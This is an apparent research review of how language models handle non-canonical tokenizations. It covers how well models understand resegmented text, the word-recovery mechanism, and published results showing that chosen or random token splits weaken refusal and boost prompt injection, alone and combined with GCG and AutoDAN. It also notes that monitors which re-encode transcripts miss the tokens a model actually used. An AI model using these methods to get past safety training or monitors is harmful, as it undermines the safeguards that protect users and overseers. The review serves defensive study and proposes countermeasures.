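*Tokenization Multiplicity* measured how often two small open models produced non-canonical splits. The models translated Wikipedia texts of 30 to 300 characters or corrected typos in them, and also answered school maths problems. The table shows the share of replies with at least one non-canonical split.

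| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting English | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Correcting German | 10.4% | 19.0% |
| Translating into French | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Translating into German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Translating into Swahili | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| Translating into Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |
| Maths problems in German | 22% | 29% |

These percentages count replies, and the rate per token is far lower. A 0.4% chance of a non-canonical split at each token makes 18% of 50-token replies non-canonical. A baseline measurement in *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. On three English benchmarks, replies from an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.00 times as many tokens as their canonical versions, so any unusual splits barely affected the total.

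Commercial models also produce non-canonical tokenizations. *Tokenization Multiplicity* found that, in German, every GPT and Claude model it tested sometimes produced the same text with different numbers of tokens, while a small Gemini model had non-canonical splits in under 1% of its replies. For some of these models, only the token count was available, so the tests missed unusual splits that left the count unchanged, and the rates for those models are lower bounds. All of the models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

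The splits also tend to persist. The team had GPT-4o mini translate longer texts into German and tracked words that it first wrote with a non-canonical split. In 88% of cases, every later occurrence of the word (up to ten) had the same split. In 10% the model returned to the canonical form, and in 2% it mixed the two. The model seems to copy its own earlier tokens, which is good evidence that it processes the split as well as the text.

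How long non-canonical tokens from a model's replies stay in its context depends on the software. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post from a research group that develops open-source tools for language models, notes that many servers rebuild the prompt from stored messages on every call. Rebuilding the prompt makes earlier replies canonical again at the next turn. The group's own training system, Miles, keeps the exact tokens throughout a task, which takes 30 to 50 turns for typical programming work. A monitor that re-encodes a transcript before analysing it works on different tokens from those the model produced and read.

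This route offers an attacker with only a text box much less than token-level access would, because the model determines which words are split, and it splits few of them. An operator can also block this route. *Tokenization Multiplicity* proposes canonical generation, which gives zero probability to any next token that would make the reply non-canonical. With BPE, the software only has to check each candidate together with the token before it.

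The team tested this on German replies that had become non-canonical, regenerating the rest of each reply from that point with and without the restriction. The restriction lowered translation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.72 to 0.70 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.71 for Qwen, and added about a millisecond per token. Accuracy on the maths problems stayed at 37% for Llama and fell from 63% to 62% for Qwen. The team attributes the slight losses to cases where the restriction forces the model to produce a continuation to which it had assigned low probability.

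## How well models understand unusual segmentations

An unusual split can help an attacker only if the model still understands the request. It might not, since it was trained only on canonical tokens.

Zheng and colleagues tested three small open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts): Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B. Each model took 20 benchmarks, standard sets of test questions on subjects such as school science, common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. The wording of the questions stayed the same. In one condition, software broke the canonical tokens into smaller ones at random, with every finer split equally likely. In the other, it split the text into single characters. The table shows average retention, the score with the unusual split as a percentage of the score with the canonical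 one.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures are high for a kind of input that was absent from the models' training. The models also rank in the same order by ordinary accuracy, so the team infers that stronger models are generally more robust.

Retention can make a poor result look decent because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters, which is 43% retention. Guessing alone would score 25%, so OLMo-2 kept only 11.4 of its original 60.4 points above chance, or 19%. Qwen fell from 94.4% to 90.8% on the same questions and kept 95% by this stricter measure. But on the Winograd test, which asks which of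 two things a pronoun refers to, Qwen dropped from 72.4% to 45.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

All three models kept more of their score on questions that required a written answer than on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that writing helps because the model replies in canonical tokens, so it has more canonically tokenized text to work from as it continues. In the multiple-choice tests, the model had to name an option immediately.

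### Finer splits cost more

The same team varied how finely the text was cut by making the tokenizer skip some of its merges at random. Skipping more merges splits the text into more, smaller tokens, and retention fell as the number of tokens rose. The trend across tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

Geh and colleagues found a similar decline in accuracy as tokenizations moved further from the canonical one. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions with four options each, on topics ranging from the capital of France to the capital of the Brazilian state of Acre. At each distance, they drew 128 random tokenizations of each question, kept the answers in their canonical tokenization, and checked whether the model assigned the highest probability to the right answer. Accuracy fell smoothly with distance in Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B, and tokenizations close to the canonical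 one lowered it only slightly.

However, the test has only fifteen questions, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. Five ask for a capital city and three are about cartons of eggs. Drawing 128 tokenizations averages out the chance effects of how the text is split, but not those of which questions were chosen. The models also only had to rank the right answer above three wrong ones, which takes less understanding than writing a useful reply. The test is decent evidence that understanding fades gradually, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much remains at any given distance.

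### Splits that improve the answer

Models do better on some tasks with a non-canonical split. Zheng and colleagues found the biggest gain in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, where Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 / 000 / 0. The team grouped them from the right instead, as people do with commas, which gives 1 / 000 / 000. Each token then covers the same place values, such as the thousands or the millions, however long the number is.

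The other gains came from splitting text into single characters. Llama's accuracy at choosing the correct description of a piece of code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. Its score rose from 66.5% to 73.5% on counting letters in a word, and from 49.7% to 57.4% on inventing a series of words to fit an acronym. The last two gains are easy to explain, since splitting a word into characters makes its spelling explicit, which the usual tokens don't. It's less clear why this should help so much with code.

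The team chose these tasks because they expected a different split to help, and tested them on one model, so the gains don't offset the losses on the 20 general benchmarks. The gains do show that a model can use the finer pieces.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested whether random splits could improve a model's results. They gave OLMo-2-7B the same mathematics and programming problems in many such splits and always took its most probable reply, so that only the split could change the answer. The more splits they tried, the more likely it was that at least one led to a correct solution. Unusual splits could hurt performance on easy problems, but they also let the model solve some problems it had missed under the usual method of sampling varied replies to the canonical prompt.

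### Why base models write nonsense

All the models in the 20-benchmark test had been fine-tuned. Base models, which haven't been, appear to do far worse. Zheng and colleagues gave everyday requests, split into single characters, to OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, two model families whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. They scored spelling by the share of words in a reply that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. No base model scored above 0.317. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, one base model began "I aam glade tio hear" and later mentioned guests in the same garbled spelling. Most of the improvement over the base models came from supervised fine-tuning.

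To find out which parts of that stage mattered, the team fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. Replies stayed fluent when training counted errors in the request as well as the reply, so the usual practice of counting only errors in the reply isn't the cause. They also stayed fluent when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the chat format's markers. With no labels or markers, so that the reply directly followed the request, the spelling score fell from 0.786 to 0.070. It was also low, at 0.181, when the team kept the markers but filled both turns with a single reply cut in two. Fluent replies apparently depend on training data that marks the change of speaker and has the second turn answer the first rather than continue it.

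The proposed explanation is that base and chat models both recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings of its own, while a chat model has learned to reply in clean prose however badly the user writes.

Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. In Word Repeat, the model had to repeat a word given in an unusual split, correcting any typos. The base model got 90.8% right and the chat model 92.0%, so the base model recognised the words about as well as the chat model did. In Identifying Misspellings, the model was given a correctly spelled word split into characters and a real misspelling in canonical tokens, and had to pick the misspelling. The base model scored 48.2% and the chat model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. These scores fit the explanation but don't quite prove it, because a model that is poor at spotting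 misspellings would also score near 50%.

If the explanation is right, much of the ability must develop during pretraining. Jain and colleagues found signs of this in OLMo-2-7B. They compared the model's internal vectors for a canonical prompt with those for other splits of the same prompt at successive points in pretraining. The vectors moved closer together in every plotted layer except the last, but never became identical. The model's success on programming problems with unusual splits also rose slowly during pretraining, then jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Its success with canonical prompts jumped at the same point, so some of the jump with unusual splits may just come from the model getting better at following instructions.

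### How a model could rebuild a word

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) argues that the early layers use both parts to assemble pieces into words, which the model matches against an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

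Their main test split words that are normally one token, such as "cats", into pieces (ca / ts). They checked at each layer whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the vocabulary's vector for "cats" than to any other. In Llama 2 7B, this was true of more than 80% of words at the best layer, and of 93.2% in at least one layer. When a typo caused the split, the vector matched the intended word only about 40% of the time at the best layer. Text altered by boundary manipulation may therefore be harder for a model to read than text that is only resegmented.

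Words that always take several tokens have no vocabulary vector to compare with. For these, the team inserted the vector of each word's last token into a new prompt that told the model to repeat a word twice. Llama 2 reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer, though it had never received such vectors as input. It never reproduced the other 22.6%, which may be missing from the inner lexicon.

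Models seem to assemble split words in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a word attends strongly to the pieces before it, and this attention then falls by up to 90%. A few layers later, the feed-forward networks add a vector that resembles the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted these additions, which occur in about 5% of layers, the share of split words the model recovered fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of additions at random had almost no effect.

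The deletions also made the model worse at using the word. Llama 2 correctly completed a sentence about a country's capital 95% of the time when the country's name was whole and 88% of the time when it was split in two. Deleting random additions lowered accuracy on the split name to 74%, and deleting the additions that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found the same two steps in twelve models but dispute that the second one is a lookup. A lookup should either find the word or miss it, but when they gradually increased the feed-forward network's contribution in an early layer of Llama 2, the result moved steadily closer to the whole word. They conclude that the network computes the word from its pieces.

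They also show that how well a model understands a split word depends on where the cut falls. Llama 2 handles "advanced" well as ad / vanced and predicts a word like "technology" next. After advance / d, which looks more sensible to a person, it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the d had started "draft" or "diet". It also handles po / or well, but not err / or. The researchers ranked thousands of split words by how close the model's late internal vector came to the one for the whole word. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the unsplit word 78% of the time in the best fifth and 24% of the time in the worst. These words were tested without a surrounding sentence, which could have helped the model.

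The model also needs more layers to rebuild a word that is split into more pieces. A word in two pieces was mostly rebuilt by layer 2 of 32, while a word in six pieces took until layer 6. This may partly explain why finer splits reduce accuracy more, since the model has fewer layers left for the rest of the task.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the extreme case, text split into single characters, in three chat models. For every character position, they listed the five vocabulary tokens closest to the model's internal vector. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it appeared in any of those lists. At the best layer, the share of recovered tokens ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and benchmark. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the recovered words from the vectors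 in early layers, but changed little when they did so in late layers.

Yang and colleagues also blocked attention between characters of the same word. When "What is the capital of France?" was split into single characters, one model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. Blocking attention only among the letters of "France" lowered this to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still favored capitals but no longer strongly favored the French one. This is good evidence that the early layers combine the letters into a word before the later layers use it.

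Recovery does not fully explain why some models cope better than others. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy from the same paper.

| Model | Canonical | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 83.5% | 25.1% |

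Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recover more words in their early layers and lose less accuracy. This relationship does not hold between families. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 54% of tokens on this benchmark and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Llama recovers most of its words in late layers, which could be too late to help, but Mistral recovers words in a pattern similar to Qwen's and its accuracy still fell to chance.

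### Languages other than English

Zheng and colleagues found that splitting Chinese text into single characters lowered Qwen's scores on two benchmarks by only 3.6 and 2.0 points. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three chat models on six benchmarks in up to 27 languages and got worse results. The table shows the average share of its canonical score that each model lost.

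| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice the 12.3% and 20.6% it lost in the English study. Language probably isn't the only reason, since the benchmarks and the random splits also differ. Zheng and colleagues only cut canonical tokens into smaller ones, which keeps every original boundary, whereas Ghosh and Jyothi sampled from all valid tokenizations, including ones like peng / uin that join letters across an original boundary.

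Their comparison between languages doesn't have this problem, and it found that accuracy in English was among the steadiest. As the splits became finer, Qwen3 stayed near its canonical accuracy in English but declined clearly in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Accuracy tended to fall more in languages whose words already take more tokens. The boundaries themselves affect accuracy, but much more in some languages than in others. In a test with sequences of almost the same length as the canonical ones, accuracy on science questions fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, while it barely moved in English, from 88.0% to 87.9%, and rose slightly in French.

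A model may also lose little accuracy because its tokenizer allows few alternative splits. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations, compared with around 10⁶⁰ for Gemma 3. Qwen3's accuracy in Gujarati hardly changed under any split. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore left such languages out of their averages.

Zheng and colleagues found that performance fell more on multiple choice than on tasks with a written answer, but the multilingual tests generally showed the reverse. The exception was Gemma with text split into single characters, which lost more on multiple choice. Models may therefore recover as they write on some tasks but not others. One of the two written tasks was mathematics, where a single misread number can make the answer wrong.

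Larger models were less affected by random splits here too. On reading questions, the loss was 14.6% for the 4B version of Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14B version. On mathematics, it was 21.1% and 16.2%. Fine-tuning on science questions using only canonical tokens made the relative losses slightly larger.

### How far meaning survives

Capable chat models can mostly still understand English text that is split in unusual ways. Benchmark scores show this, and research on word recovery offers a plausible mechanism. Weaker models do much worse when text is split into single characters, and some do little better than guess. Performance losses in other languages can be several times those in English. A model may also understand a word under one split but not another. We know least about rare names and technical terms, because most research on mechanisms used words that are normally a single token.

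Averages over random splits probably understate how much of a model's understanding an attacker could preserve. An attacker who can send token numbers can try different splits until one works, and experiments by Jain and colleagues show that the chance of at least one good answer grows with the number of tries. A model that loses a quarter of its accuracy on average may still understand a well-chosen split, and such a split is dangerous if it weakens refusal more than understanding.

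Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Larger models in the same family usually handled unusual splits better, so today's largest models probably understand them at least as well as the best ones tested here.

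## How much refusal weakens in chat models

A model that understands an unusually split request might still refuse it. Geh and colleagues tested this on three open chat models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, by changing how harmful requests were split into tokens while keeping the wording the same. Their experiments provide nearly all the direct evidence on how resegmentation affects refusal.

The models were small. The refusal experiments probably used the same versions as the fifteen-question test of understanding, which had 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters, but the paper gives sizes only for that test.

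### Random tokenizations of one request

The team tested a single sixteen-word request for malicious software to harm a financial institution. They drew 16 random tokenizations of the request at each distance from the canonical one and had the model reply 32 times to each. The StrongREJECT evaluator scored the replies. The request has about a hundred characters, and so about a hundred possible distances, which makes roughly 50,000 replies per model.

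Compliance tended to be lowest with the canonical tokenization and to rise with distance from it. It seemed to keep rising in OLMo 2, but in Llama 3 it rose and then fell. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the request and that OLMo 2 retains it better. Zheng and colleagues found that their OLMo 2 coped worse with unusual splits than their Llama did. The two results may not conflict, because their Llama had 8 billion parameters and the one here probably had 1 billion.

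The StrongREJECT formula multiplies non-refusal by answer quality, so the score can peak at a medium distance if refusal and understanding both fade as distance grows. Suppose a model complies in 40% of its replies at a medium distance, with an average answer quality of 0.6. Its score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it complies in 80% of replies at a long distance, but with an average quality of only 0.2, its score falls to 0.16 even though it refuses far less often. So Llama 3's decline doesn't mean that its refusals came back.

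Random sampling needs no search and no access to the model's probabilities, only a way to send token numbers, so the result is worrying for anyone who runs a server that accepts them. However, the result comes from a single request, and a different one might have given a flatter or steeper curve. *Adversarial [Token,iza,tion]*, a poster on the same work by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, makes the modest claim that some of the sampled tokenizations got past the model's safety training.

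### Choosing the tokenization

The team then replaced random sampling with a search for a tokenization that makes the model more likely to begin its response by complying. This search requires access to the model's output probabilities.

The tests used three sets of harmful requests, mostly in English: AdvBench with 520 requests, Malicious with 100 and Masterkey with 45. Each model replied 32 times to every request. Besides the StrongREJECT score, the paper reports the harm rating from 1 to 5 that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave each reply. The last two columns of the table give the share of replies rated 5.

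| Model | Requests | Score, canonical | Score, chosen | Rated 5, canonical | Rated 5, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | AdvBench | .023 | .275 | 1.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3 | Malicious | .176 | .517 | 5.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 | Masterkey | .272 | .451 | 9.7% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 | AdvBench | .020 | .150 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 2 | Malicious | .042 | .104 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 | Masterkey | .219 | .290 | 7.4% | 11.5% |
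| OLMo 2 | AdvBench | .015 | .214 | 0.3% | 10.8% |
| OLMo 2 | Malicious | .036 | .238 | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 2 | Masterkey | .231 | .370 | 8.5% | 13.4% |

Both measures rose in all nine rows, but the size of the effect depends a lot on whether it is expressed in relative or absolute terms. Llama 3's score rose about twelvefold on AdvBench and by two thirds on Masterkey, though the absolute gains were closer, at 0.252 and 0.179. Much of the relative difference comes from the starting points, because all three models already gave partly useful answers to many Masterkey requests in canonical form, which left less refusal to remove.

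Taken together, the two measures suggest that Llama 3 often complied fully with the Malicious requests, while OLMo 2 mostly complied only in part. OLMo 2's StrongREJECT score on these requests averaged .238, but only 9% of its replies got the top harm rating. Even if each of those replies had a perfect StrongREJECT score, they would contribute just .09 to the average, and the rest would have to come from partly harmful replies. Llama 3 averaged .517, and its share of top-rated replies, 39.4%, could account for most of that. This arithmetic is rough because the two judges apply different criteria. Gemma 2 rarely produced a top-rated reply to these requests.

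Geh and colleagues print Llama 3's highest-scoring reply to one of the requests, which asked for a program that breaks into databases and steals information. With canonical tokens, even the highest-scoring reply was a refusal. With the chosen tokenization, the model called the task hypothetical and then sketched a design in general terms. Some of the design is nonsense, such as a step that removes "lethal or naked-eye identifiable information" from the data. The reply is not a refusal, but it probably wouldn't be much help to anyone trying to build the program.

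The team capped replies at 256 tokens, or very roughly 200 words, so the scores cover only the beginning of an answer. A longer reply might have become more harmful, or the model might have later refused.

The paper's standard errors, about .007 on Masterkey, may be too small. That figure is consistent with treating all 1,440 replies (45 requests times 32) as independent, but replies to the same request tend to resemble each other. In the worst case, where all replies to a request score the same, the true standard error would be √32 (about 5.7) times larger, or about .04. Llama 3's gain of .179 on Masterkey would still be too large to explain by chance, but Gemma 2's gain of .071 might not be. AdvBench has more than ten times as many requests, and all three gains there are far larger than the standard error even in the worst case.

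A more serious gap in the comparison is that it has no row for random tokenizations. The single-request experiment suggests that random splits also weaken refusal, so some of the gain in the table may come from unusual splitting itself and some from the search. Without scores for random splits of the same 665 requests, we can't tell how much each contributes. This matters in practice because many more people could use random splits than could run the search.

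The scores may be too low in one respect, because the team lacked the computing power to run the full search. They describe their results as a lower bound on what it could achieve.

### Compared with other jailbreaks

The same experiment included three attacks that change the text:

- GCG, the standard suffix search, adds an optimised string after the request.
- AutoDAN writes text around the request with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate texts and keeps the best.
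- FFA puts the request inside a fixed template that gives the model a pretext for answering.

The table gives StrongREJECT scores for each attack on its own, with the highest in each row in bold.

| Model | Requests | Resegmentation | GCG | AutoDAN | FFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | AdvBench | **.275** | .073 | .060 | .022 |
| Llama 3 | Malicious | **.517** | .311 | .173 | .159 |
| Llama 3 | Masterkey | **.451** | .258 | .146 | .211 |
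| Gemma 2 | AdvBench | .150 | .170 | **.429** | .109 |
| Gemma 2 | Malicious | .104 | **.385** | .336 | .127 |
| Gemma 2 | Masterkey | .290 | .291 | **.294** | .215 |
| OLMo 2 | AdvBench | .214 | .044 | .239 | **.447** |
| OLMo 2 | Malicious | .238 | .070 | .281 | **.513** |
| OLMo 2 | Masterkey | .370 | .211 | .360 | **.438** |

Resegmentation was the strongest attack on Llama 3 by a wide margin, and GPT-4o mini's ratings support this. It never came first on Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. It was the weakest of the four attacks on Gemma 2 for the Malicious requests, and FFA beat it on OLMo 2 in every set. Three attacks on Gemma 2 scored .290, .291 and .294 on the Masterkey set, which is too close to count as a win for any of them.

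Llama 3 seems unusually resistant to the older attacks. On Masterkey, all three scored lower than the plain request, which scored .272. Geh and colleagues suspect that Meta trained Llama 3 on known jailbreaks, deliberately or not. If so, resegmentation leads on this model partly because the older attacks were already less effective, and training on unusual splits might shrink that lead. The older attacks could also score low because their added text makes the answers worse, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

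The strength of the rival attacks also depends on how well the team ran them. GCG ran for 100 optimisation steps and might have done better with more. The token-handling repairs in *AdversariaLLM* raised GCG's success rate on some models, so a ranking decided by a few hundredths could easily change with a different implementation. Several of Gemma 2's results look that fragile, but Llama 3's don't.

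A higher score doesn't make resegmentation the bigger threat, because the other three attacks, unlike resegmentation, produce text that a person can at least try on a text-only service.

Resegmentation doesn't change a request's wording, so an attacker can combine it with an attack that does. The team combined it with all three attacks, using tokenizations they had chosen for the bare request. The score rose in 24 of 27 comparisons. The three exceptions were all on Gemma 2. For example, AutoDAN's score on AdvBench fell from .429 to .390.

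The biggest effect was on OLMo 2, when the team added resegmentation to AutoDAN:

| Requests (OLMo 2) | Canonical | Resegmentation | AutoDAN | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | .015 | .214 | .239 | .670 |
| Malicious | .036 | .238 | .281 | .697 |
| Masterkey | .231 | .370 | .360 | .612 |

On AdvBench, resegmentation alone added .199 to the canonical score and AutoDAN alone added .224. Together they added .655, well above the .423 sum of their separate gains. The same holds for the other two sets. A developer who tested the attacks only separately would badly underestimate their combined effect. On the Malicious requests, GPT-4o mini gave its top harmfulness rating to 63.8% of replies under the combination, compared with 19.3% under AutoDAN alone and 9.0% under resegmentation alone.

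On Llama 3, by contrast, every combination of resegmentation with a familiar jailbreak scored lower than resegmentation alone. Combining attacks therefore does not always make them more effective. The result is consistent with Llama 3 having learned to recognise the older attacks.

### Prompt injection

The paper's prompt-injection study tests whether resegmentation also makes a model more likely to follow an instruction the user didn't write. A user sends a harmless request, such as a question about making apple pie, and an attacker appends an instruction to ignore everything else and print an offensive sentence. The user's request keeps its canonical tokens throughout, while the attacker's instruction has canonical tokens in the baseline and a chosen tokenization in the test.

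The 11 requests, 8 versions of the attacker's instruction and 5 offensive sentences made 440 combinations, and each model replied 64 times to each. Resegmentation raised the average success rate from 5.8% to 77.0% on one model, from 36.6% to 74.6% on another, and from 24.0% to 47.8% on the third. Success rates under resegmentation varied widely between combinations, with standard deviations of around 30 percentage points.

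Many of the 440 combinations are near-duplicates. Two of the eleven listed requests are identical, the eight instructions are the same sentence with different capitals or separator lines, and one of the five offensive sentences combines the other four. The study therefore shows that resegmentation strongly helps one particular instruction, but it does not test subtler ones, such as an instruction to leak data or call a tool.

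The test for success was also crude. A reply counted if it contained the offensive sentence and none of a list of refusal phrases. The list includes "sorry", "apologize", "unable", "do not" and "legal", which appear in many replies that aren't refusals. Three of the eleven harmless requests ask for an email to a teacher or a store manager, and an email asking for more time on homework may well contain "unable" or "apologize". If the model wrote the offensive sentence and then that email, the test would record a failure. Geh and colleagues also saw models censor or misspell the offensive words, and the test missed those replies too.

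The test could also err in the other direction, by counting a response as a success when the model quoted the sentence to object to it but avoided the listed phrases. The search also aimed at the exact sentence that the test looked for, which favours resegmentation over the baseline. The team applied the same test to both conditions, so it's hard to see how flaws like these could produce a jump from 5.8% to 77.0%, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

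A low baseline could mean that the model refused to be offensive, or that it simply answered the user's question and ignored the rest. The test can't distinguish these, so the results are evidence more about control over a model's output than about refusal.

### Replications and newer models

Geh and colleagues presented the work at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the refusal results since, though several teams have built on the method for other purposes.

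Steger and colleagues came closest to a replication, but they used the search to find tokenizations that make a model choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Random tokenizations alone lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by 29.8%. One form of training helped models cope with random tokenizations, but it protected them significantly less well than two alternatives when the search chose the tokenization. This suggests that the search can find damaging splits that random sampling tends to miss.

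If a search over tokenizations can also push a model into wrong answers to ordinary questions, its success at jailbreaking doesn't prove that refusal is especially fragile. The single-request experiment with random splits is better evidence of that fragility, since nothing in it steered the model towards compliance, but it's also the smallest experiment in the paper.

Other follow-up work has not tested refusal. Jain and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Ghosh and Jyothi used newer models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but only on ordinary tasks, and they point out that the safety result has been shown only for English. Their findings make the effect in other languages hard to predict. In many of those languages, models lose more of the meaning of unusually split text, which would lower the quality of harmful answers, but refusal might also be weaker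 to begin with.

Later evidence on refusal itself comes from boundary manipulation. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) altered characters in harmful requests so that the tokenizer split the words most relevant to safety. They tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen-3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection, and were ones the models had refused in their original form.

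The alterations removed the usual first token of a refusal in 80% to 100% of cases, but only 48% of those cases ended in a harmful reply, ranging from 29% to 65% depending on the model. So about four in ten of the refused requests got a harmful answer overall.

Li and colleagues had three automated judges score the replies. The judges agreed on which results were worse, but the absolute success rates varied by up to 18 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. Geh and colleagues also used automated judges and no human raters, so their absolute figures may be uncertain by a similar amount. The comparisons between canonical and chosen tokenizations are more reliable because the same judge scored both sides.

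The newest chat model tested in any of this work is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a large commercial model. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) reports that respelling words by their sound, such as "fone" for "phone", still got past the model's safety training. The attack requires only the ability to send the model text. Because respelling changes the text, the result is evidence about boundary manipulation, not resegmentation.

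The newest models with published refusal scores for resegmentation seem to be the three that Geh and colleagues used, all available by early 2025. Tests of either method on a chat model released in 2026 are hard to find. Today's leading models are far larger and have had much more safety training. They probably understand unusual splits better than a 1-billion-parameter model does, which would make any harmful answer more useful. Whether they would also refuse more reliably is unknown, but someone with token-level access could find out fairly easily.

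## Why refusal fails when meaning survives

A model that understands an unusually split request well enough to answer it should also understand it well enough to refuse. Geh and colleagues call this a seeming contradiction and trace it to the way developers train refusal. Their explanation, with what later papers have added, rests on four claims:

1. The model recovers the meaning of a request from unusual tokens.
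2. The examples that teach refusal contain only ordinary tokenizations.
3. Refusal depends on signals from particular tokens, such as those of a word that names the harm.
4. Pretraining is large enough to spread meaning to other tokenizations, but safety training is too small to spread refusal to them.

A model gives each reply y a probability P(y | v) that depends on the token sequence v it receives. For a harmful request with the canonical tokenization v\*, safety training lowers P(y | v\*) for harmful replies and raises it for refusals. It never directly adjusts the probabilities for other tokenizations of the same text, which change only because the model computes them with the same parameters. How far this change carries over remains an open question.

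There is good evidence that capable models recover meaning, at least in English. But Yang and colleagues found that when Llama-3.2-3B received text as single characters, its early layers recovered only about a quarter of the canonical tokens, yet removing that quarter badly damaged its answers. A model may therefore work from only some of the words. If the word that names the harm isn't among them, the model could grasp the topic of a request and miss the danger.

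### What the safety data contain

Training data almost certainly contains no resegmented examples, because developers store the examples as text, which the tokenizer then splits in the standard way. It may contain fragmented tokens like those produced by boundary manipulation, since ordinary misspellings also fragment words, so someone has to check the data for them.

Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. When they tested the scan on prompts fragmented at the strengths that attacks use, it caught at least 99% of them. If the 30,000 examples were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one example in 10,000 is deliberately fragmented.

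The scan could have missed lighter damage, such as ordinary typos. It also covers only public data. Commercial developers don't publish their safety examples, some of which may well include obfuscated requests by now, since such attacks are widely known.

### Why a flipped signal is not yet harm

Li and colleagues measured refusal mainly at the first token of the reply. This choice goes back to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. If so, an attack that gets the model past those tokens may meet little resistance.

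Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, turned the idea into a number. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. At the first step of the reply, they take

gap = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any affirmative token

The refusal token's probability divided by the affirmative token's is e^gap. With a gap of 2, the refusal token is about seven times as probable, and with a gap of −1 it is about a third as probable. Safety training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of harmful prompts in three model families, but the margin it created could be small.

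In the later study, fragmenting the safety-related words flipped the refusal signal on at least 80% of the refused prompts, which presumably means the gap changed sign. Only about half of these flips led to a harmful reply.

The other half can turn out harmless in several ways. The first token may not determine whether the model refuses, since "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to". A reply that opens with "Sure" can turn into a warning two sentences later. The model may also have misread the fragmented word and answered a different, harmless question, or answered the right question too vaguely to be useful.

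The gap predicts behaviour better in some models than in others. Li and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.84 across all five models. This means that, given one random case with the behaviour and one without it, the gap would rank them correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual models ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. In the lowest-scoring model, the first token is a poor guide to what the model goes on to write.

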